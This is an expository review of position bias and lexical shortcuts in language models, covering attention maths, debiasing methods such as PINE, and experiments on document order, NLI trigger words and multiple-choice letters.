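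Models showed a similar pattern on a simpler task, in which they had to find a random key in a list of key-value pairs and return its value. With 300 pairs, the accuracy of one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% at the worst position. It scored 100% when the key appeared both before and after the list, because the causal mask no longer kept the list's tokens from attending to the key. But putting the question both before and after Wikipedia passages hardly changed how accuracy varied with position.

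Nelson Liu and colleagues also compared MPT-30B before and after instruction training. Both versions had the U shape, but the gap between the best and worst positions shrank from nearly 10 points to about 4. The Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters also had the U shape, with and without further training, while the 7-billion version was biased only towards the end.

Instruction training therefore didn't create the U shape, and pretrained models aren't generally free of position bias. The bias could still come from data, since the pretraining text might itself be skewed.

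### How the causal mask favours early tokens

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain how the design alone could favour some positions. Write the attention weights of one layer as a table *A*, where *A<sub>ij</sub>* is the share that token *i* takes from token *j*. To follow information through several layers, multiply their tables:

$$P = A^{(t)} A^{(t-1)} \cdots A^{(0)}$$

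*P<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of token *i*'s context that comes from token *j*, either directly or through other tokens.

If each token in a four-token text spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, then after one layer 25% of the fourth token's vector comes from each token. In the second layer, the fourth token again takes 25% from each vector, but the first token now makes up all of its own vector, half of the second token's, a third of the third's and a quarter of the fourth's. The first token's share of the fourth token's vector therefore rises to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4, or 52%.

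| Layers | First token | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| 3 | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |

After ten layers the first token's share is 99.7%, although no layer favours it. Wu and colleagues prove that the same happens with uneven attention, as long as the model's parameters stay within fixed bounds. The share of any later token *j* shrinks exponentially with depth:

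$$P_{ij} \le C\,\bigl(1 - (j-1)\varepsilon\bigr)^{t}$$

Here *C* and *ε* are constants between 0 and 1. The proof depends on softmax, which never gives a permitted token a weight of exactly zero, so every route from the first token keeps a nonzero weight. Limiting each token's attention to a window of recent tokens slows the process but doesn't stop it.

The proof covers networks that consist only of attention layers. Real transformers also add each token's previous vector back after every attention step, which preserves more of the token's own content. The first token therefore doesn't dominate completely, but there is still a tendency toward it.

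### How rotary encoding favours nearby tokens

Rotary position embedding works against the mask by favoring nearby tokens. If a query and a key *x* tokens apart point in the same direction before rotation, their dot product afterwards is proportional to cos(*xθ*), where *θ* is the angle added for each position. The cosine is largest at zero distance. With *θ* at 1/10,000 of a radian, a typical value for the slowest-rotating pair of entries, it is 0.995 at 1,000 tokens and 0.54 at 10,000.

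For faster pairs, the cosine rises and falls over short distances, so these pairs don't consistently favour nearby tokens. Wu and colleagues analyse only the slowest pair, because earlier research found that models mostly use slow pairs. Under that assumption, the attention weight falls roughly as *e* to the power −*cx*²*θ*², where *c* is a constant.

Over several layers, this decay competes with the growing number of routes from earlier tokens. The calculation is easiest for a simpler encoding called ALiBi, which subtracts *m* from the attention score for each token of distance. After *t* layers, the influence of a token at distance *x* is, up to a constant factor,

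$$\binom{t+x}{x}\, e^{-mx}$$

The first factor counts the routes. One more token of distance multiplies it by (*t* + *x* + 1)/(*x* + 1) and multiplies the second factor by *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>. Influence peaks where these two changes cancel, at about

$$x^{*} = \frac{t}{e^{m}-1}$$

With *m* = 0.1, the peak is about 190 tokens back in a 20-layer model and 380 in a 40-layer model. Deeper models therefore favour earlier text, while a stronger decay shifts the preference towards later text. Rotary encoding has the same two effects, though its decay is much weaker.

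This formula has only one peak, so influence is lowest at one end of the text, never in the middle, and the formula alone can't produce a U shape. Chowdhury's untrained network did produce a U shape, but in that network the last token had a direct route to the output.

Wu and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the U shape depends partly on the training data. They trained small attention-only networks to find the one item among eight that matched a query and return its label. When the matching item appeared equally often in each position during training, the networks still favoured early items, and more so with more layers. The U shape appeared only when the matching item was more often in the first and last positions. From this data, networks with a causal mask but no position encoding learned to favour only the first position, while networks with rotary or absolute encoding learned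 to favour both, with or without a mask.

### Removing order effects with PINE

The mask and the position encoding are the only parts of a transformer that depend on order, because all the others process each token's vector separately. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, use this fact to make a model ignore the order of interchangeable documents. Their method, PINE, needs no training and changes attention in three steps:

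1. Every document can attend to all the others, including later ones. Inside each document the causal mask stays, so the order of words still counts.
2. For each pair of documents, PINE calculates how much one attends to the other without position encoding. It adds up the attention weights and divides by the length of the document that receives the attention.
3. PINE then assigns new positions. A document that attends to others counts itself as last and puts the most important of the others closest.

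If document 1 attends more to document 2 than to document 3, PINE uses the order 3, 2, 1 for document 1. It uses a separate order for document 2. None of the steps uses the order of the documents in the prompt, so if PINE runs in every layer, the output must be the same whatever that order is.

Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench, where a model chooses the better of two answers. The table gives accuracy on the reasoning questions.

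| Model | Better answer first | Better answer second | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

They report gains of 8 to 10 points in most cases, measured from the random order. But a random order should score about halfway between the two fixed ones, and in the first four rows it scores lower than both, so something else must have differed in those runs. Measured from the halfway point, PINE's average gain over all nine models they tested is 3.6 points instead of 7.1, and Qwen1.5 72B loses almost 7 points.

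On question answering with Llama 3 70B, PINE scored 1.2 points above the ordinary model's average with 10 documents and 2.0 points below it with 20. PINE removes the worst case but doesn't reliably raise the average. It also took about eight times as long with 20 documents, although Wang and colleagues hadn't optimized their code.

PINE proves that order affects a model only through the causal mask and the position encoding, but a bias that works through them can still come from the training data. In Ko and colleagues' experiment, BERT learned from its training data to prefer first sentences. BERT has no causal mask, so this preference must have worked through its position encoding.

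#### Why FlanT5 is a special case

Liu and colleagues' FlanT5 model gets its information about order from a relative position encoding. The causal mask can't explain how the model reads a document, because the encoder doesn't have one and the decoder's mask covers only the output.

Nelson Liu and colleagues tested two similar models. Flan-UL2's accuracy varied by only 1.9 points across positions when the input was within its 2,048-token training limit, but its accuracy curve became U-shaped with longer inputs. Flan-T5-XXL, which had a training limit of 512 tokens (about 400 words), behaved similarly. Many news articles are longer than that, so if FlanT5-large has the same limit, it could neglect the middle of a long article even before fine-tuning.

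Within that limit, the assumption that the base model has little position bias is reasonable for FlanT5 but much less safe for the decoders that make up most current models. If someone used SOD with a decoder, the base model's outputs could pass on a U-shaped bias.

### What training adds to the design

Salvatore and colleagues' experiments with 64-item lists show how a model's design and its training task combine to produce position bias. In one task, models had to recall the last one to seven items, with a cue setting the number and each number equally likely. This taught them to favour the end of the list, because the final item was always needed but the seventh from the end only one time in seven. The other task, recalling the whole list, made decoders start from the beginning. It had the same effect on a recurrent network, an older design that reads tokens one after another, so this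 preference doesn't require attention.

In the transformers, the preference for the beginning depended on attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Salvatore and colleagues disabled layers in which the first token received more than 80% of the attention on average. Overall recall got worse, especially for the beginning of the list, and the GPT-2 models lost their U shape. Recall of the last few items hardly changed. The two ends of the U therefore seem to have partly separate causes.

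They interpret the U shape as an adaptation to a mixture of tasks, some of which need the whole text and others only its latest part. But their lists are artificial, and they didn't measure how often each kind of task occurs in ordinary pretraining text. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model also recalled almost everything after learning both tasks, although it began its answers from both ends of the list.

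Training can also weaken the bias without any change in the model's design. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes the bias to long-context training that doesn't teach models that important information can appear anywhere in the context. Training Mistral-7B on questions about segments of about 128 tokens within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens produced a model that lost much less information from the middle.

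Preference training is another possible source. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found position bias in reward models, which score a language model's answers during this training. A language model could learn the bias from these scores. But in Nelson Liu and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning and preference training together barely changed how the largest Llama 2 model's accuracy varied with the position of the relevant information.

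The U shape isn't universal either. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally favoured the most recent text and often did better on the middle of a long input than on its start. According to *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025), the advantage of the beginning weakens as the input fills more of the model's context window, while the advantage of the end stays the same. This roughly fits Wu and colleagues' formula, because the start of a long enough text is far beyond the distance at which influence peaks.

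### Scale, examples and language

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* has the broadest measurements. Li, Li and colleagues tested eight models for it in 2026. The smallest has 1.7 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion. They also tested GPT-5.2, whose size OpenAI hasn't published.

Their multiple-choice test used about 14,000 English questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with 57 subjects. They asked each question four times, placing the correct option at A, B, C and D in turn. The table gives Δ, the gap in points between the best and worst placement. "Steps" means the prompt included an instruction to think step by step.

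| Model | No examples | Five examples | Steps | Steps and five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

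Li and colleagues conclude that scale greatly reduces position bias, but most of the evidence comes from the smallest model. Among the other seven, the average Δ lies between 3.8 and 8.2, and Qwen3-235B does worse than Qwen3-8B. Total size may be the wrong measure, because Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only about 3 and 22 billion of their parameters for each token. In order of parameters used per token, the Qwen3 models have average Δs of 20.7, 8.2, 5.4, 6.6 and 3.8, a much steadier decline.

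The 56.9 depends heavily on the prompt, since the same model had a Δ of 15.3 without examples. Li and colleagues suggest that correct labels may be unevenly distributed among the five examples. If so, the model picked up a shortcut from the prompt, without fine-tuning. When the prompt had no examples, the instruction to think step by step lowered the average Δ from 8.0 to 3.5, but it didn't help GPT-5.2, whose largest gap came with both the instruction and examples.

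The gaps were often much larger in the four languages other than English. These tests also used step-by-step prompts, with 1,425 questions in each language.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
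| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

GPT-5.2's gap of 20.8 points in Chinese is far too large to be chance. The transformer's design can't explain it either, because the same model has a gap of only 3.6 points in English. Less training data in a language might explain some of the larger gaps. But Qwen3-32B has a small gap in three of the four languages and a very large one in Arabic, which looks more like a specific fault. For example, a model might sometimes write an option's letter in another script, which an exact-match score would count as wrong.

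In the document test, Li and colleagues tried the one useful document in five different positions among 20. They used 500 questions per language and left out Japanese.

| Model | Average | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.0 | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
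| Qwen3-235B | 3.2 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models still had a U-shaped curve, but it was shallow compared with GPT-3.5's drop of more than 20 points. With 500 questions, a Δ of 2 is a difference of ten answers, some of which must be chance. The test was also easier than the one from 2023, because Li and colleagues filled the input with random documents, while Nelson Liu and colleagues used passages that a search system had ranked as relevant to the question.

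### Models that reason at length

Li and colleagues describe models that write a long chain of reasoning as "nearly immune to position bias". They tested this on DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 with reasoning on and off. Reasoning made V3.2's accuracy more even across positions on both tasks. V4's accuracy on multiple choice was already nearly even without reasoning, and reasoning made the model less accurate.

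To find out why reasoning helped, they examined 65 document questions on which V3.2 did better with it. In 38% of them, the version without reasoning had failed to compare conflicting documents. In another 28%, it had missed the most relevant document, and the remaining cases had no clear cause. Reasoning probably helps because the model copies the relevant facts into it, which puts them close to the answer wherever they were in the input. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* supports this explanation, reporting that when models found the right information, their accuracy in reasoning about it hardly depended on its position and, for some models, was almost constant.

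*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found less benefit from reasoning. It had four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters make economic choices with and without explaining their reasoning first. With reasoning, the estimated position bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, where 0 means no bias. For Qwen3 8B it went from 0.31 to −1.14, a stronger preference in the opposite direction. Reasoning also made the choices more consistent overall, which may have inflated the estimates. The models were small and were given a simple instruction to explain themselves, so the result doesn't contradict what Li and colleagues found for DeepSeek.

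*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) looked at where models put the correct option when they write multiple-choice questions. Larger models didn't spread correct answers more evenly across positions, and reasoning versions did only slightly better than ordinary ones.

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence in *Tampered ML* that reasoning models are not immune to position bias. They took 1,858 experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one added flaw. Reasoning models had to choose the sounder design in each pair, once in each order. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single trials but in both orders for only 43% of pairs, so it was right in exactly one order for about 46%. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, was right in both orders for 77.9%.

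Ebadian and colleagues ran each trial only once, so some of this inconsistency would occur even if the order stayed the same. They had also removed pairs that several models solved in both orders, which makes inconsistency look more common than it is. But chance should affect both orders equally, and when models were right in only one order, it was usually the one with the sound design first. In most of these correct choices, the model's reasoning identified the flaw (92% of the time for Opus 4.6), so the models weren't simply picking the first option. Reasoning may remove order effects when the answer is easy to check, as in Li and colleagues' tests, but leave them in close judgements.

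None of these experiments fine-tuned a model on skewed data, so they don't show whether scale or reasoning would protect a model from learning a shortcut. Li and colleagues also didn't test any Claude or Gemini models, and there are models newer than GPT-5.2. Song, Zheng and colleagues found only small order effects in one of these, GPT-6.1-sol.

### Does order matter in real retrieval?

Many AI systems search a collection of documents and put the best matches into the prompt. The results can include several useful passages or none, along with distracting ones that seem relevant but don't contain the answer. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* that this mix makes position matter less, because a favoured position makes useful passages more helpful but also makes distracting ones more harmful.

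A passage's distraction score is the probability that a model answers a question from it after being told to decline if the answer isn't there. With the better search systems, the top ten results for over 60% of questions included at least one passage scoring above 0.8. In a prompt with five passages, such a passage misled Qwen 2.5 7B 36–44% of the time when placed at the beginning or end, and 28–34% when placed in the middle.

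With one useful passage and four harmless ones, Qwen's accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.7% depending on where the useful passage was. Cuconasu and colleagues then arranged the top five results of a real search in different ways. In the "favoured places" arrangement, the best-ranked results went in the positions where the model had been most accurate.

| Model | Best result first | Best result last | Random order | Favoured places |
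|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 |

None of the arrangements differed significantly from a random order, and Cuconasu and colleagues conclude that position has only a marginal effect in practice. The table supports this for the two larger Llama models, but Qwen's best and worst arrangements differ by 3.2 points, nearly as much as the 3.7 points in the controlled test. Putting the best result first, furthest from the question, gave the lowest or joint lowest score for all four models. A developer with a small model might therefore gain a little by putting the best result last.

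*Attention Basin* (Yi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. Yi and colleagues estimated which positions receive the most attention in each model and moved the most important documents or examples there, which substantially improved the performance of ten models. The tasks may explain the disagreement. Cuconasu and colleagues asked for single facts, which one passage can supply, while Yi and colleagues used questions that require several documents, so a model has more chances to miss necessary information.

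## The argument that the three biases are one problem

Liu and colleagues argue that lexical bias is a type of position bias in two sentences of an appendix. With the missing steps filled in, the argument for treating all three biases as one problem looks like this:

1. A generative model receives the whole task as one sequence, so every cue has a position.
2. A trigger word in a hypothesis comes after the field "Hypothesis:", so it is a positional cue.
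3. Lead bias, relative position bias and lexical bias all come from skewed training data, and all hurt performance on items without the cue.
4. One method reduces all three.
5. Biases that share a cause, a harm and a remedy are one problem.

Liu and colleagues state premise 2 explicitly but only half of premise 1. They write every task as generation from a prompt but draw no conclusion about cues. They also say that skewed data teach models shortcuts and that SOD reduces all three biases, but they don't give either as a reason for grouping the biases together. Premise 5 is added here because premises 3 and 4 have no bearing on the conclusion without it.

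Premises 1 and 2 support the claim that lexical bias is position bias. Premises 3 to 5 support only the weaker claim that the three biases belong together, whatever they are called.

### Having a position and depending on it

A model has position bias only if its output changes with the position of the information. Every word in a prompt has a position, as does every word in BERT's input, because BERT also reads a premise and a hypothesis as one sequence, with a separator between them. But a word's position may not affect the output. A spam filter that blocks every email containing "lottery" has no position bias, because it would block the email wherever the word appeared.

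Calling a cue positional because it comes after "Hypothesis:" also makes the term too broad to distinguish position bias from any other shortcut that a model can learn from text. For example, Yuan and colleagues rewrote premises in the style of the Bible ("And Severn said unto him"), and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 70.0%. The archaic words all come after "Premise:", so this would count as position bias too.

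Classification raises a further difficulty because an NLI label doesn't appear in the input. With lead bias, position can determine the output, since the model copies or rewords the text at that position. In NLI, a word follows "Hypothesis:" in every item, whatever the correct label is, so that position gives information about the label only through the word that fills it.

Lexical bias includes word overlap as well as trigger words. Word overlap is a relation between the premise and the hypothesis, so it doesn't come after any one field.

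### A word in a particular field

Liu and colleagues could reply that the cue is "nobody" in the hypothesis, not the word alone, and that the hypothesis is a place in the prompt. This is the best defence of their view, and the data support its first claim. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) points out that SNLI's give-away words appear in the hypothesis, which makes them a hypothesis-only bias.

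This is because SNLI pairs each caption, which serves as the premise, with one hypothesis of each kind, so a word in a caption appears with each label about a third of the time. If "nobody" occurs in 30 captions, those captions have about 30 entailments, 30 neutral hypotheses and 30 contradictions. The word is therefore useless as a cue in a premise, even though it almost always indicates a contradiction in a hypothesis.

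The second half of the reply is weaker because a field is a sentence's role in the task, and the name "Hypothesis:" marks that role wherever it appears. A prompt can put the hypothesis before the premise without changing the task. If a model still reacts to "nobody" in the hypothesis, it is responding to the sentence's role rather than its position. Gururangan and colleagues' fastText classifier also learned SNLI's cues from hypotheses alone, without field names and with almost no information about word order.

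### Moving "nobody"

A thought experiment can distinguish these accounts. Suppose a model that tends to answer "contradiction" when a hypothesis contains "nobody" is given three items whose correct label is entailment. Any bias towards "contradiction" then shows up as an error.

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The café has closed and everyone has gone home. | Nobody is in the café. |
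| "Nobody" moved to the premise | Nobody is in the café. | The café is empty. |
| Synonym in the same place | The café has closed and everyone has gone home. | Zero people are in the café. |

If the bias is positional, it comes from the position after "Hypothesis:", regardless of which word is there. If it is lexical, the word causes it wherever the word appears. If it is field-bound, the word causes it only when it appears in the hypothesis.

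| Version | Positional | Lexical | Field-bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Pull | Pull | Pull |
| "Nobody" moved to the premise | Pull | Pull | No pull |
| Synonym in the same place | Pull | No pull | No pull |

The purely positional account can be ruled out without running the experiment, because it predicts the same pull in every NLI item. The result for the item with "nobody" in the premise distinguishes the lexical account from the field-bound one. If the pull disappears there, a fourth version can test whether the model relies on the field's role or its position in the sequence. This version keeps the original sentences and their field names but puts the hypothesis before the premise. If the pull remains, the model is relying on the field's role. If it disappears, the cue is a particular word at a particular place in the sequence, and Liu and colleagues would be partly right.

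The synonym might still pull the model somewhat toward "contradiction" because the model has linked that label to the idea of absence instead of to one word. Song and colleagues list such concept shortcuts separately from lexical ones. In their example, a model sees negative labels on sentences about cities and then associates cities that weren't in the examples with the negative label too. A pull that survived several synonyms would therefore be better evidence of a concept shortcut than of a position bias.

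### Swapping premise and hypothesis

The closest real experiment predates large language models. In *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?*, Wang, Sun and Xing (2018) swapped the premise and the hypothesis in test pairs for six NLI models. If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, so swapping a contradiction pair changes which field each word is in but not the words themselves or the correct label.

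Accuracy on contradictions fell by 5 to 18 points for all six models. ESIM's fell from 86.1% to 70.1%. A purely lexical account predicts no loss, so the result favours the field-bound account. However, the new hypotheses are the old premises, which have their own style, so the displaced trigger words may explain only part of the loss.

InferSent had the largest drop, from 85.9% to 68.2%. It encodes the premise and hypothesis as separate vectors before combining them, so a trigger word in the hypothesis has no position relative to the words in the premise. A model can evidently associate a cue with one field, the premise or the hypothesis, without reading both as a single sequence.

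Entailment usually works in only one direction (a poodle on a beach is a dog outdoors, but not the reverse), so a good model should stop answering "entailment" for most pairs when the premise and hypothesis are swapped. Five models did, giving that answer for between 8% and 42% of swapped pairs, but the sixth, ADV, still gave it for 86.0%. Wang and colleagues don't explain this, but reliance on word overlap would produce it, because overlap doesn't depend on which sentence is the premise.

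They also trained models on data in which they had swapped the premise and hypothesis in half of the contradictions and neutral pairs. InferSent's accuracy on items with an added negation rose only from 48.8% to 49.7%. This makes sense if swapping only turns a cue tied to one field into a cue tied to the word itself. After the swap, "nobody" also occurs in premises, but still mostly in contradictions.

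### Where a trigger stands in the prompt

With a generative model, researchers can plant a trigger in the prompt and choose where it goes. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) did this for sentiment classification in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, using prompts with four worked examples. They added the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the examples with one label, then to test reviews with the other label. A model that had learned to associate the sentence with the first label would misclassify those reviews.

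On the movie-review dataset SST-2, OPT-13B was 96.0% accurate with ordinary prompts. Its accuracy fell by 33.7 points on reviews containing the trigger, and by 20.6 points when the trigger was a single common word. When the trigger was in the examples but not in the test reviews, accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points, so the model was reacting to the link between the trigger and the label, not just to odd text.

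Tang and colleagues then put the trigger at the beginning, at the end or at a random position. The loss was largest when the trigger was at the end and smallest when its position was random. A purely lexical bias would cause the same loss at every position, while a purely positional bias would need a fixed position, which random placement doesn't provide. The result suggests that the word is the cue and that its position changes the strength of its effect.

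The experiment by Tang and colleagues doesn't show why the trigger's position matters. A trigger at the end is closest to the label. A trigger in a fixed position also makes the test review look more like the examples, which may be why both fixed positions had larger effects than random ones. In another task, extracting names and dates, OPT-13B lost only 3 to 8 points, compared with 15 to 35 in classification. Tang and colleagues suggest that the loss was smaller because the trigger's position varied, but the task changed as well. They tested only GPT-2 and OPT models with at most 13 billion parameters.

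Yuan and colleagues added harmless text, such as "red is red" repeated five times, to the start or end of the premise or the hypothesis. For seven of the eight models, accuracy was lowest when the extra text was at the start of one of these two fields. They conclude from this pattern that models rely more on the beginning of sentences.

| Model | Start of premise | End of premise | Start of hypothesis | End of hypothesis |
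|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77.6 | 79.7 | 76.4 | 71.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.3 | 56.0 | 48.0 | 50.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 50.7 | 62.8 | 55.1 | 62.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51.8 | 62.0 | 53.8 | 55.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 50.6 | 47.1 | 47.3 |

But the field containing the extra text mattered about as much as the text's position within the field. Averaged over all eight models, accuracy was 3.2 points lower with the extra text in the hypothesis than in the premise, and 2.8 points lower with it at the start of a field than at the end. Each placement used a different quarter of the test items, so differences of this size could come from the items. The extra text also has no link to any label, so the experiment tests distraction rather than trigger words.

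Moving the worked examples has a larger effect of place. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) describes four places for an unchanged block of examples: the start or end of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the start or end of the user's message. Moving the block changed almost half of a model's predictions in some cases. The paper gives the largest change in accuracy as 20 points in one passage and 50 in another. Since the words stay the same, no lexical account can explain this. However, moving the block from the system prompt to the user's message changes its role as well as its place, the same confound as with "Hypothesis:".

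### An option's letter and its slot

Multiple-choice questions allow a cleaner test. Each option has a letter, which counts as a word, and a position in the list. Ordinary questions don't separate the two, because B always comes second.

A single ordering therefore can't separate them. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system for answering questions about scientific literature chose D for 22 of 50 questions, which could be a preference for the letter or for the last slot. The remedy was to ask each question with the option texts in three different orders and take a majority vote. This should weaken both preferences, but it doesn't show which one caused the choices of D. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) has the same limitation. It moved the correct answer through all four slots and found that some models avoid D, but they could be avoiding the letter or the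 slot.

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position in 20 models. They measured bias with RStd, the standard deviation of a model's recall across the answer letters. Recall for the letter A is the share of questions with the correct answer A that the model gets right. For example, recalls of 70%, 66%, 62% and 58% give an RStd of 4.5.

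They changed the questions in two ways. In one, they shuffled the letters but not the options, so the list might run B, D, A, C. Any remaining preference for a letter couldn't come from its usual slot. In the other, they removed the letters and had the model choose an option by its text, so only a preference for slots could remain. The table gives RStd for GPT-3.5 Turbo on two exam-style benchmarks.

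| Options | MMLU | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Normal letters | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Shuffled letters | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| No letters | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The bias persisted when the option letters moved and nearly disappeared without them, so Zheng and colleagues attribute it mainly to the letters. Position bias was irregular: it was still pronounced in Llama 30B and Falcon 40B without letters, and in two Llama 2 models the total bias rose slightly on MMLU and ARC. Removing the letters also makes the model write out a whole option instead of one letter, which could affect the bias too.

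*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) used the same kind of shuffling and called the results inconclusive, because the change in bias varied widely between models. When rare symbols replaced the letters, the models still favoured some symbols over others.

#### Reversing only the letters or only the order

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, have the best design. They asked each question twice and counted how often the answer changed. In one comparison, they reversed the letters but left the options in place. In another, they reversed the order of the list but kept each option with its letter. In a third, they reversed the options under fixed letters, as someone shuffling a test normally would.

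A model that always picks the same letter will change its answer only in the first comparison, and one that always picks the same slot will change its answer only in the second. The results for Winogrande, where every question has two options, come close to both extremes. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

| Model | Letters reversed | Order reversed | Options reversed under fixed letters |
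|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same letter | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Always the same slot | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.3 | 96.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 88.7 | 3.8 | 99.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.3 | 20.1 | 100.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 40.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 15.1 | 45.6 | 61.6 |
| PaLM 2 | 23.9 | 10.3 | 34.6 |

The 7-billion-parameter Llama model almost always chose its answer by slot, while the 13-billion-parameter model chose by letter. The two look identical under an ordinary shuffle (last column), because nearly all their answers change. This is the clearest evidence that a bias towards a word differs from a bias towards a position, even when both have the same effect in normal use.

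Wei and colleagues found that PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 were more sensitive to order than to letters in 17 of 18 comparisons over six datasets, with PaLM 2 on Winogrande the only exception. This seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues, who also tested GPT-3.5 but attribute the bias to the letters. However, Zheng and colleagues use RStd, which measures an overall preference for some letters, while Wei and colleagues count every changed answer. Like Δ, RStd can miss order effects that cancel out across questions. GPT-3.5 could therefore prefer certain letters overall and still be more sensitive to order, in ways that differ from question to question. The two studies also used different versions of GPT-3.5.

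Option letters can weaken a model's preference for a position. When the models in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* wrote multiple-choice questions, they put the correct answer first more often without letters than with them. But Zheng and colleagues found that removing the letters usually reduced bias when models answered questions, so letters and position can reinforce each other in one task and counteract each other in another.

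#### Word and place inside the model

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) looked for the two signals inside nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asked what one person loves. A model could find the answer using the position of the right clause, the name in the question, or a direct pointer to the answer word.

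To tell these apart, they ran the model on a second list, in which Ann comes second and loves pie, and asked about Ann. They then copied the model's internal vector for the last token into the run on the first list, where the question was about Tim. If the vector encodes Ann's place in the list, the answer should become "jam", which goes with the second person in the first list. If it encodes her name, the answer should be "ale", which Ann loves there. If it points to the answer word, the answer should be "pie".

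The models used all three methods, in proportions that depended on where the clause was. In lists of 20 clauses, they relied mainly on place at the beginning and end, but place accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle, where the other two signals dominated. A formula combining all three signals had 95% agreement with the models' predictions. Although these are normal methods of finding information rather than biases, they show that a model can represent a word and its place separately and use both for the same answer, so a cue can be partly lexical and partly positional.

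### Shared causes and remedies

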